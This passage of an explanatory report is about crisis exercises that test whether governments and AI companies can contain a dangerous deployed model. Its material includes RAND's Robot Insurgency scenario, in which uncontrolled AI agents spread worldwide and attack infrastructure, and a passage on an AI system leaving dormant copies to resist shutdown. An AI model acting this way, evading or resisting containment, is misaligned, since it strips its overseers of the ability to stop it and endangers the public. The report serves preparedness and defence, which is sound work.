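# Crisis exercises that test whether a dangerous AI model can be contained after deployment

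## What containment requires and how exercises test it

Crisis exercises are rehearsals for emergencies. Governments, hospitals and airports have long run them to find faults in their plans while those faults are still easy to fix. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now also run them to prepare for cases where an AI model already in use turns out to be dangerous and someone has to stop it.

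A *deployed model* is one in use outside its developer's test environment, by customers, partner companies or the developer's own staff. *Containment* means stopping it from doing further harm. Suppose a model with several million users has started helping criminals break into hospital networks. Someone has to notice, then establish that the reports are true and that the model is to blame. Someone has to decide how to respond, and probably a different person has to carry out the decision. Someone then has to check that the break-ins have stopped. The exercises test whether all this would happen in time.

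*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why a model tested before release may still need to be contained afterward. Tests miss some dangers, and others arise only later, when people find ways to make a deployed model more capable, for example by connecting it to outside tools.

Not every such emergency is a *loss of control*, a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes this definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and notes that other writers use the term more broadly. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the legal texts that use the term. The hospital case is not a loss of control in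 this sense, because the model does what criminals ask and its developer can still switch it off if the developer finds out and decides to act.

### The steps, and who holds them

Gruetzemacher divides containment into detection, verification, response and recovery, an order close to what the US standards institute NIST sets out for computer security incidents. Response involves three jobs that can fail separately: deciding what to do, doing it, and confirming that it worked. Counting each of these as a step makes six in total, and no single organisation is responsible for all six.

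The developer is usually best placed to detect a problem, because requests and answers pass through its systems. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it scan them automatically, re-test the model at intervals and collect reports from users, outside researchers and the press. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company learns from investigative journalists that agents running on its model are working to destabilise a small country's government. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Other parties can see things that the developer cannot. A business customer sees what the model does inside its own product, a cloud host (the company whose data centres run the model) can monitor the machines, and security agencies may know which criminal or state groups are active.

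An alert then needs verification. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a method from cybersecurity that sorts alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and correct detections of something harmless, such as the company's own staff attacking the model as a test. The developer can settle many of these questions from its own logs. But logs of a model's answers do not show what happened inside a hospital's network, so the developer may need that information from the hospital or a security agency. Verification takes time, and Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

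The decision to contain a model tends to pass upward through the company. In the scheme that O'Brien and colleagues describe, an analyst tells the director of the company's security operations centre, a team that typically watches for incidents around the clock. The director then tells the chief information security officer or calls an emergency meeting. O'Brien and colleagues want a written plan, or *playbook*, that sets out in advance who does what and in what order, who may decide, and who takes over when the top people are unavailable. Senior staff need not be the only ones with authority to act. Any worker on Toyota's production line may pull a cord that halts the line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers could consider a similar arrangement. A regulator may want a model stopped sooner than its developer does, and whether the regulator can insist depends on the country's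 law.

Whoever decides whether to stop a model is under pressure to wait, because stopping it breaks the products customers have built on it. In some industries, the interruption could itself cause deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, but, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Those cases are therefore weak evidence that a company would act as fast with a model that thousands of businesses rely on.

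The decision-maker has four measures to choose from, alone or in combination:

- *Restriction* limits who may use a model or what it may do, for example by blocking accounts, capping the number of requests per hour or switching off the model's tools.
- *Rollback* replaces the model version in service with an earlier one.
- *Withdrawal* ends access for all users while the developer keeps the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model.
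- *Shutdown* stops every running copy of the model that the responsible party can reach.

Other writers define these terms differently. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, use "shutdown" both for pulling a model from the market and for cutting the power to its machines, although a withdrawn model can go on running on the developer's own computers. The milder measures can also fail. A rollback helps only if the older version lacks the fault, and a company that cannot tell may have to pull several versions at once. Restriction can keep the service available to those who most need it, such as emergency services, but the remaining access is still a risk. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping a few vetted customers connected, then cuts them off too because attackers could break into their accounts.

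Engineers at the developer carry out the containment measures, as do engineers at the cloud host if the model runs on someone else's machines. The technical methods and the time required vary by measure. Customers must also switch to a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts provide for this in advance.

Responders can easily forget to confirm that containment has worked. If a monitoring screen shows no more traffic, they know only that traffic has stopped on the routes it covers. Gruetzemacher considers a harder case, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. The system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the controls are relaxed. He therefore uses "containment" more narrowly, to mean halting the incident, and wants responders to remove the threat as a separate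 task before anyone lifts the controls.

Recovery means repairing the model, restoring service and finding out what went wrong. It can involve more parties than the original decision did. O'Brien and colleagues recall that after AstraZeneca paused a Covid-19 vaccine trial, it needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to resume.

Several of these steps involve governments, and may involve more than one at once. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, defines preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats that involve AI. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A foreign government's citizens may use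 the model, or data centres on its territory may run it. Gruetzemacher argues that if the system has spread across borders, responders will have to either coordinate with other states or violate their sovereignty.

### Why the form of deployment matters

How much a developer can do alone to contain a deployed model depends on where its weights are. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

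In the simplest arrangement, only the developer serves the model, through an app or through an API, an interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Every request passes through the developer, which can therefore refuse them all. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework for models whose developer, or another company upstream of the users, keeps this control.

Some developers also offer a model through cloud partners. A partner may hold a copy of the weights or run the servers, so the developer's own shutdown switch can leave the partner's service running until someone there acts too. Responders then have to reach a second company, with its own night staff and customers, under a contract that may not cover emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues want partners to adopt the same tools and procedures in advance, which is sensible, but the two companies' procedures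 might still not work together during an incident.

Developers also use models internally, for example as agents that write code for their own staff. No customer will complain about such a model and outsiders may not notice odd traffic, so detection depends on the developer's own monitoring. A regulator might not know that the model exists. Stopping it is easier because no outside business depends on it, but could be much harder if the agents have access to the systems that engineers would use to stop them.

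An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the restrictions they discuss are largely unenforceable for such models. A leak can put a closed model in the same position, which is one reason for governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, as *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises. Once copies have spread, responders have to act on the machines that run them. Hosting companies might refuse to run the model. As a more extreme measure, Gruetzemacher considers cutting networks and even power supplies, and accepts that in the gravest cases this would itself do catastrophic damage. An exercise about an open-weight model is therefore largely a test of public authorities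 and infrastructure operators, and a good result is weak evidence that a developer could stop a model it serves itself.

### Types of exercise

Emergency planners had sorted their exercises into types long before anyone ran one about AI. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides them into discussion-based exercises, in which people talk about what they would do, and operations-based exercises, in which they do at least some of it.

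A hypothetical example helps compare them. The monitoring system raises a severe alert at 3 a.m. Under the playbook, the security desk responds to severe alerts at night by phoning the on-call engineer, who can roll the model back.

| Exercise | What participants do | What becomes of the 3 a.m. call |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to an overview of plans, powers and procedures | A speaker explains that there is an on-call engineer |
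| Tabletop exercise | Say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, touching no real system | Participants say whom they would call |
| Wargame | Make moves, as opposing players, that change one another's situation | One side places the call and the other side makes its next move |
| Drill | Carry out one function, usually within one organisation | Somebody dials the number at 3 a.m. and times the answer |
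| Functional exercise | Run the management of the response in real time, while organisers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment | The engineer answers, and managers must give orders about a simulated model |
| Full-scale exercise | Respond together with other organisations, with real staff and equipment | The developer, its cloud host, a customer and an agency all try to reach one another at once |

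FEMA also lists the workshop, a meeting that produces something, such as a new procedure. A playbook might come out of one.

A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion that usually lasts hours, not days, according to the comparison of exercise types in the UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024). Participants can also play the roles of people whom no organiser could recruit for a drill. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an AI scenario in which participants played members of a US National Security Council committee.

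A tabletop exercise can reveal confusion about who gets the 3 a.m. call. The developer's staff may name the on-call engineer while the cloud host's staff name an account manager who works office hours. Participants may also find that nobody knows whether the engineer can act without a director's approval. A morning's discussion is enough to find these faults, but everyone will assume that the engineer answers the phone. Someone has to place the call to learn whether the phone is on silent, the number belongs to someone who left in the spring, or the engineer answers at once but finds that her password has expired.

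IT departments have long made checks of this kind. They test whether staff can complete a call tree, the list of who phones whom, within a time limit, and NIST (2006) is a guide to tests, training and exercises for organisations' IT plans. An *operational drill* is a timed exercise in which staff carry out the response on real or replica systems. The term covers FEMA's single-function drill and larger exercises, as long as people do the work instead of describing it.

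FEMA expects clear procedures to be in place, and staff to know them, before a drill begins. A drill therefore shows whether people can follow the plan, but it is a poor way to find out that the plan is wrong. An engineer who responds within forty seconds may be rolling back the wrong model. Her speed is also no evidence that the chief executive would approve a withdrawal that would lose the company its largest customer. If she knew the drill was coming, her response time is weak evidence of how quickly she would act in a real incident.

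A *wargame* adds an opponent. British civil planners call it a stress test, the less military term that the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) prefers. Players are divided into groups called cells. In each turn, a red cell, which plays the threat, describes what has happened, a blue cell responds, and the red cell challenges the response. Decisions carry over into later turns. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control, which end when somebody breaks the link that drives them, from adversarial ones, in which the AI system adapts to whatever the responders do. A fixed script can represent an accident fairly well, but an adversary needs someone to play it, and the result then depends on how well that person guesses what an AI system would do.

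The Cabinet Office says live exercises, which involve real staff and equipment, are often the most expensive kind and the slowest to prepare. It treats tabletop exercises as a foundation for more demanding ones. It also says that nobody can consider a plan reliable until an exercise has shown it to be workable. A tabletop alone provides limited evidence of that, because it shows only that people can describe the plan and agree on it.

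### The parts of an exercise

Every type of exercise starts from objectives. The Cabinet Office wants organisers to settle these before they write any story, and to make them specific enough to measure. One of its examples is whether a national crisis cell can work at full capacity for 48 hours. For an AI model, the objective might be to replace the version in service within thirty minutes, or to find out who would authorise a withdrawal on a Sunday. The choice limits what organisers can learn from the results, since an exercise built around the second objective yields no evidence on the first.

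The scenario is the story participants respond to. It need not be the most likely course of events, but the Cabinet Office asks that it be credible enough for participants not to argue with it. The Cabinet Office also warns organisers against assuming that things will go well.

An *inject* is new information that the organisers give participants during the exercise, such as a call from a journalist or a report that the rollback has failed. The UK Resilience Academy publishes a worked script in which an organisation loses its computer systems on the first working day after a holiday weekend. Twenty minutes into the session, all staff receive an order to log off and shut down their hardware. The organisers also make senior managers unavailable, so the others must find out what they are allowed to decide without them. An AI exercise could do the same with the one executive who can approve a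 withdrawal.

A facilitator presents the scenario, asks the questions and keeps the discussion on topic. In larger exercises, a control team does this work and releases the injects. Observers record what participants do and compare it with criteria the organisers set beforehand. A debrief follows, often in two rounds, one before people leave the room and another some days or weeks later.

The *after-action report*, which British guidance calls a post-exercise report, records what the exercise showed and what should change. Most of what outsiders know about an exercise comes from this document, so they need to distinguish what the organisers scripted from what the exercise revealed. If the script made the executive unavailable, the finding is that nobody else knew whether they could act without her, not that she was absent. The Cabinet Office is suspicious of exercises that go perfectly, since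 the time could have been spent testing a weaker plan. It also asks organisations to track whether they make the changes a report recommends. A later exercise can then check whether a change worked. For example, some months after the company names a deputy, someone can phone the deputy at 3 a.m.

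## Tabletop exercises with senior officials

RAND, a US policy research organisation, has run tabletop exercises on AI crises and publishes after-action reports on them. When the first report came out in October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios over the previous year. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about thirteen people in each two-hour session. Girven says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict what will happen.

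The scenarios involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that by one common definition could perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human, or its less advanced precursors. Many concern jobs, energy or rivalry with China and have little to do with stopping a deployed model. Two sets of exercises deal directly with containment. One uses the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which AI agents have escaped everyone's control and are attacking infrastructure around the world. RAND's European arm ran the other with officials in three countries. In it, criminals misuse FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has the government's backing.

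### The Day After format

RAND calls its method "Day After" and used it long before its work on AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, for example, drew on such exercises to study threats to the information systems behind electric power, money flows and air traffic. In the Robot Insurgency report, Smith and colleagues explain why the method suits AGI. They expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. It would therefore help to know beforehand what officials would be missing in a crisis.

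A session lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen participants, who need no preparation. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the US president. Each participant represented the interests of one official's post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who had called the meeting.

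In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads the participants in discussing what the response should achieve, which of their fictional staffs' options they prefer, and what each option might lead to. The committee settles on advice for the president. The second turn jumps forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and the committee repeats these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks the participants what they now think of their first advice. In some sessions, they also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or reduced its effects.

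The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants assume that politics, technology and the weak points in computer systems are much as they are today, unless the scenario specifies a change.

A notetaker listens for *key issues*, the judgements on which the participants' advice depends; *capabilities*, the things they wish they had; and *playbooks*, the plans they wish someone had written. For example, the person playing the Treasury secretary might refuse to back any response until she knows whether a foreign state controls the agents. The key issue is who controls the agents, the capability is a way to trace them, and the playbook is a plan for what each department does after the trace.

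RAND analysts watch the sessions, compare the notes from several runs, and write the report. Some of the findings are the analysts' inferences, because the notetakers also record what a discussion implies. In Robot Insurgency, for example, participants thought it would be valuable to capture and study versions of the AI model, and Smith and colleagues inferred that the government would need the technical means to do this quickly.

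The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with many different groups, but it limits how far any one group can get. A two-hour session with sixteen people leaves each person less than eight minutes to speak, before subtracting time for the briefings.

### An attack with no known culprit

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide, but the government cannot work out who is behind them. Participants must advise on whom to hold responsible, how to respond and how to prevent a repeat.

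The second turn begins a week later. The committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems around the world and are taking control of factories. Nobody controls the agents or knows their motives, and they do not communicate.

By this point, a developer's usual measures offer little help, because the agents are running on other people's machines and the committee does not know who made them. The scenario therefore tests whether a government could work out what was happening and choose a response. It reveals little about whether a developer would have noticed the problem earlier, when the agents might have been easy to stop.

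All four groups debated who was responsible for the first attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | Desired member |
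| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks fast, before the agent spreads further | Necessary partner |

Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The conflict is clearest over China, since a government can hardly mobilise forces against China and ask it for deep technical cooperation in the same week. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue agent look easier to combine, because both involve working with China.

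Wrongly blaming China for something that rogue agents had done could make containment much harder, because the president would lose the partner he needed to stop the agents. Participants also feared that other states might take advantage of the confusion, and asked for ways to deter them.

Although uncertainty about the culprit was a reason to wait, participants also had reason to act quickly because they didn't know what attack might come next. Every group wanted to know what else to expect, and participants said that not knowing would push them toward more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

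Participants suggested steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. By isolating data centres, a government could begin to contain the agents while its analysts were still arguing about whether China was responsible. Smith and colleagues call such steps "no-regret" responses because the case for them does not depend on the culprit, but the steps could still do harm. Isolating a data centre could, for example, cut doctors off from their patients' records.

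"Attribution" also covers several questions that matter to different people. Participants wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner and to find out whether the attack was deliberate. Diplomats need to know about intent before they accuse anyone. Engineers would be more interested in which model the agents run on and where the copies are, because the model's developer may know its weaknesses or be able to cut off some of the copies. If engineers can learn this first, they don't have to wait for a finding on intent.

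The organisers withheld the culprit's identity and then asked about it, so every group predictably discussed attribution. The sharp conflict between the groups' responses is more informative, as is the fact that they could still find some measures to take before they knew whom to blame.

### Switching off machines nobody has counted

All four groups also wanted to switch off equipment that the agents might have infected, but questioned whether the United States could do this on a wide scale. Smith and colleagues call this a shutdown. It would stop vehicles, robots and industrial equipment, but copies of the agents could keep running on other computers.

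Participants therefore asked about switching off only the riskiest systems. Officials would first need to know which cyber-physical systems (physical machines controlled by software) are in use in the country. They would then need help at very short notice from the companies that build, sell and operate them, some of which would be abroad because some of the machines are imported.

An infected machine might also ignore a remote command. Some participants suggested that manufacturers build physical shutdown switches into their products. In two runs, participants who worked backwards from the crisis discussed the security and civil-rights problems that such switches could create. For example, a system that lets an official stop every delivery robot in a city would be a good target for an attacker.

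Participants wanted a list of which critical infrastructure to disconnect first, but they had to start from the broad sectors that the US Department of Homeland Security treats as critical. Those sectors are too coarse for this purpose, because an official who knows only that water is critical does not know which treatment plant to take offline first, or whether its staff can work the pumps by hand.

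Participants also expected the emergency measures to do serious economic and social damage, but could not estimate how much. They asked for analysis of both the benefits and the harm, because without it the committee could not tell whether disconnecting a power station would save more people than it endangered.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted backup systems to restore essential services such as finance, food supply and health care. In each group, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. Isolating data centres could interfere with that, because the defenders may need some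 of the same computers.

Another weak point was the government's ability to understand the agents. Participants wanted it to be able to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, but said that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Some proposed a government team, and others proposed a rapid-response arrangement with AI developers. Either would also need information from the owners of the affected networks, because the government has limited ability to monitor what an AI system is doing on them. An exercise that included the companies would better test whether they would share this information promptly.

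All groups agreed they would need international cooperation, including with China, and that setting it up during the crisis would take too long. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that both sides already knew how to use. The US government did not announce an AI-incident channel with China until September 2026, more than a year after the first of these runs.

Every group recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Participants in only one of the four runs pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the telecommunications network, so ordinary calls and messages might be unreliable. The other three groups' advice relied on communications that might not have worked. An operational drill could cut off the usual lines to test whether participants can coordinate without them.

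Two groups considered how the public would react. Some participants thought the scale of the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that people would wreck equipment the country needed and might make the crisis worse. Neither group settled the question, but both wanted a plan for what to tell the public.

Many participants thought that an effective response might be almost impossible once a rogue agent had spread this far. RAND's organisers decided how far the agents had spread in the scenario, so this view is weak evidence about how hard a real agent would be to stop. But it explains why the participants put so much weight on preparing beforehand.

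### Who was at the table

The participants played senior officials, but most had not been officials themselves. Of the 50 people Smith and colleagues list, 17 were current or former members of the US government, and 11 of those 17 took part in the fourth run.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
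| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The fourth run comes closest to a real meeting of senior officials, and the third is mostly a discussion among junior analysts. Any result that appeared in all four runs, such as doubt about a wide shutdown, must have appeared among the eleven officials. Smith and colleagues do not say whether officials or analysts raised the problem of compromised communications.

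The officials were well qualified to judge how the US government makes decisions. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior appointees from several administrations. Participants with a government background generally had at least five years' experience making senior-level decisions or implementing policy.

The participants may have been less likely to know what could be switched off. Smith and colleagues say they invited current officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. They do not mention Homeland Security, the department whose list of critical sectors participants borrowed. When a group says it has no detailed list of what to unplug, the list may not exist, or the person who keeps it may not have been invited. An organiser could phone the department afterwards to find out.

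The selection method also favoured people who already took the subject seriously. RAND began with offices that had dealt with AI policy, then added agencies that AGI might affect, policymakers who had expressed an interest in AI, and people recommended by invitees and its own experts. This was a sensible way to choose participants for a discussion of AI agents, but their reactions are a poor guide to how officials in general would respond, because a sceptical official might spend most of the first turn doubting that AI was involved.

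### FlowGPT: a model the government had paid for

The scenario closest to an ordinary emergency with a deployed model comes from Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, which used the Day After method, fifteen to twenty officials played Cabinet members.

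In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The model does what its users want, so nobody has lost control of it in the technical sense. The government knows which company made it, and has publicly supported and funded that company as a national champion.

The officials first struggled to decide whether they were in a crisis. In Robot Insurgency, this is obvious as soon as people die in Los Angeles. A steady rise in criminal hacking is harder to recognize as a crisis, because police forces and security agencies deal with some hacking every day. Participants spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding to it. They wanted thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis.

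Such a threshold would have to be based on something officials can measure during the incident. The number of hospitals under attack might work, if hospitals report attacks quickly. The share of attacks that involve FlowGPT would be more relevant to a decision about the model, but harder to determine without the developer's records.

The officials also lacked a reliable way to assess the model. They relied on the risk assessments that the developer chose to provide, which might be biased in the developer's favour. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they could not decide which to protect first. Each gap makes the other worse. If FlowGPT is good at finding flaws in a particular kind of hospital software, ministers need to know how good it is and how many hospitals use the software. If they know only one, they might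 restrict a model that threatens almost nobody or leave a dangerous one in service.

The government's investment made a decision even harder. To act against the developer, a strategic asset, ministers would have to admit a failure of governance and accept political and economic damage. The developer had a commercial reason to delay stopping its own model, and the ministers who might have overruled it had reasons to delay too.

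The same investment could give the government some influence over developers. Shamir and colleagues point out that public funding and procurement can be used as leverage to get more information from them. A grant agreement could, for instance, require the company to hand over its misuse records within a day of a request. Ministers would have to include that condition before the crisis, while the company was still seeking the grant.

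In the second turn, ministers lose most of this leverage when a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Since anyone can download it, ministers can no longer control criminals' access through one company. They probably don't fund the competitor either, so they can't threaten to cut its funding.

The open-weight model also weakens the case for withdrawing FlowGPT, because if criminals can switch to the new model, withdrawal mainly hurts FlowGPT's lawful users. Withdrawal could still delay any criminals who lack the computers or skill to run a model themselves, but this advantage would shrink as soon as someone offered the open-weight model as a service. A cabinet that had accepted serious political damage to withdraw FlowGPT in the first turn might therefore have gained only a short delay.

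The officials' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems ranged from limiting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. RAND's summary of the exercises reports the main issues for the three countries together and omits each group's final choice, so it does not show whether the German, Dutch or French group would have withdrawn FlowGPT.

Participants disagreed about whether officials should share intelligence about the threat only with a small circle of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing would help more countries defend themselves, but hostile governments could also learn which attacks work. Participants found negotiation during the crisis too slow and wanted international arrangements that could take effect quickly. The American groups had reached much the same conclusion about China.

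The officials also had to decide what to tell people. They found it more useful to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk than to issue broad warnings or say nothing. For example, a hospital's IT manager can act on a message that identifies the software to update tonight, but not on a general announcement that criminals are using AI.

### What RAND's other games add

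Some of RAND's other scenarios raise containment as one problem among several. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

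The participants' advice depended partly on whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Restricting a model can stop people whom no intelligence agency has identified, which pursuing particular groups cannot do, but it also takes a tool away from legitimate biologists. Participants also discussed a related tension between security and scientific and commercial progress.

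In this scenario, withdrawing the model might prevent another weapon, but it would not stop the virus already spreading from person to person. That may be part of why participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which would help whether or not anyone restricted the model.

Several other games also deal with governments' dependence on what companies choose to disclose. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an American company claims to have built AGI and asks Washington for immediate support, as China announces a $200 billion programme to build it too. According to Girven, the need for credible technical verification was a common theme across the game's six runs. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games about economic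 and social disruption, recommends that governments build the capacity to evaluate advanced models independently and write playbooks for dealing with powerful AI firms, with options up to emergency intervention.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about AI with an influence campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Even without a rogue agent, the players in seven games struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. They also found that state and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. For example, a town's emergency manager might have to decide whether to cut power to a data centre without knowing which hospital depends on it. RAND recommends that the government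 form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests, because the games share a method and an organisation, and Gregory Smith is an author of the Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift, Two Moonshots and Societal Warfare reports. If RAND's scenarios tend to give the AI company better information than the government has, participants will keep asking for independent evaluation.

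Some games probably also appear in more than one report, so adding up the totals may count them more than once. RAND has published a synthesis of another 26 games, which it ran between June 2025 and February 2026. They cover five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and energy politics on the Korean peninsula. The synthesis on economic and social disruption also includes the Business and Civil Society scenario and covers an overlapping period. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, either played in Europe or set there.

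### Missing plans and untested measures

A single session can reveal a missing plan if the right people attend. If the officials who would have to order a shutdown cannot say which systems to stop or whom to call, the government has something to fix, even if any other group could have answered. Sessions can also show, without a large sample, that informed people disagree on questions such as whether civilians should destroy robots.

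The sessions cannot show whether a containment measure works. In Robot Insurgency, even if a group advises isolating every suspect data centre in the first turn, the second turn opens with agents spreading around the world, because RAND wrote it in advance. In the FlowGPT sessions, the open-weight competitor likewise arrives whatever the Cabinet has decided about FlowGPT.

These sessions also cannot show how often officials would choose a measure. If only half of all comparable groups would doubt that a wide shutdown was feasible, all four groups would still express that doubt one time in sixteen by chance. For the three European sessions, the figure is one in eight. Both figures assume that the groups are a random sample and that each faces the same exercise, and neither assumption holds.

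Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario and its options between runs, using earlier sessions to sharpen the discussion. This is a reasonable way to improve an exercise, but if the organisers sharpen a question because one group found it difficult, the next group's difficulty with it is not wholly independent evidence. The changes also make it harder to compare officials with analysts. The run with eleven officials came last, so any difference from the earlier groups could come from the people or from the revised scenario.

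Participants also face no real consequences for their choices. A real minister who withdrew FlowGPT would have to face the developer's employees, the customers and the colleagues who had approved the funding. The exercise can bring these pressures into the discussion, as the FlowGPT scenario did, but a German official playing a Cabinet member only has to imagine them.

RAND plans to run Robot Insurgency again with some of what earlier groups lacked. Future groups may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or may play a version in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. They may also receive draft playbooks to criticise. If RAND randomly assigned participants to versions with fast or slow attribution and kept everything else the same, it could learn whether faster attribution changes the advice officials give. Engineers would still have to test whether anyone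 could carry out that advice.

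## Exercises that AI companies join or run themselves

The officials in RAND's sessions often lacked resources that AI companies have, such as records of how customers use a model and engineers who can analyse an unfamiliar one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, saw the same imbalance in real policymaking, where technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025). If those companies join an exercise, officials can at least ask people who may know the answers. Companies can also run their own exercises without officials.

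### A break-in past an AI email guard

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps public bodies and companies defend their computer systems. On 13 June 2024, it held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies, other agencies and foreign governments, led the session.

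CISA named thirteen of the participating companies, including OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and two large cloud hosts, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Four smaller firms, Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, sold products to protect AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the departments of Defense and Justice also sent people, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop (2024). Such a group can follow an incident from a developer to its cloud host and then to a customer, with people present who know each business.

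Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes an exercise in which hackers get past an AI agent that an organisation has customised to defend its email system. In three modules, participants practised limiting the damage, sharing information and working together.

Because the organisation customised the agent, no single participant could fully explain how the hackers got in. The organisation knows what it changed, the developer of the underlying model knows how the model behaved before the changes, and a security company may have seen the same trick used on someone else. They would have to combine what they know to work out whether other customers are at risk.

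The organisers kept some of the government participants out at first. In a real break-in, the company often finds out before the government does, and officials learn of it when somebody decides to tell them. Leaving some officials out of the initial briefing makes that decision part of the exercise, so organisers can see when the companies choose to call them and how much they say.

The main benefit CISA reported was better contacts. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, said the exercise helped CISA identify the right people to contact at companies when an AI incident happens, and helped companies do the same for the government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. A better contact list would help in an emergency at 3 a.m., but it goes out of date as people change jobs.

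### Trying out the draft playbook

Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice the size of the first.

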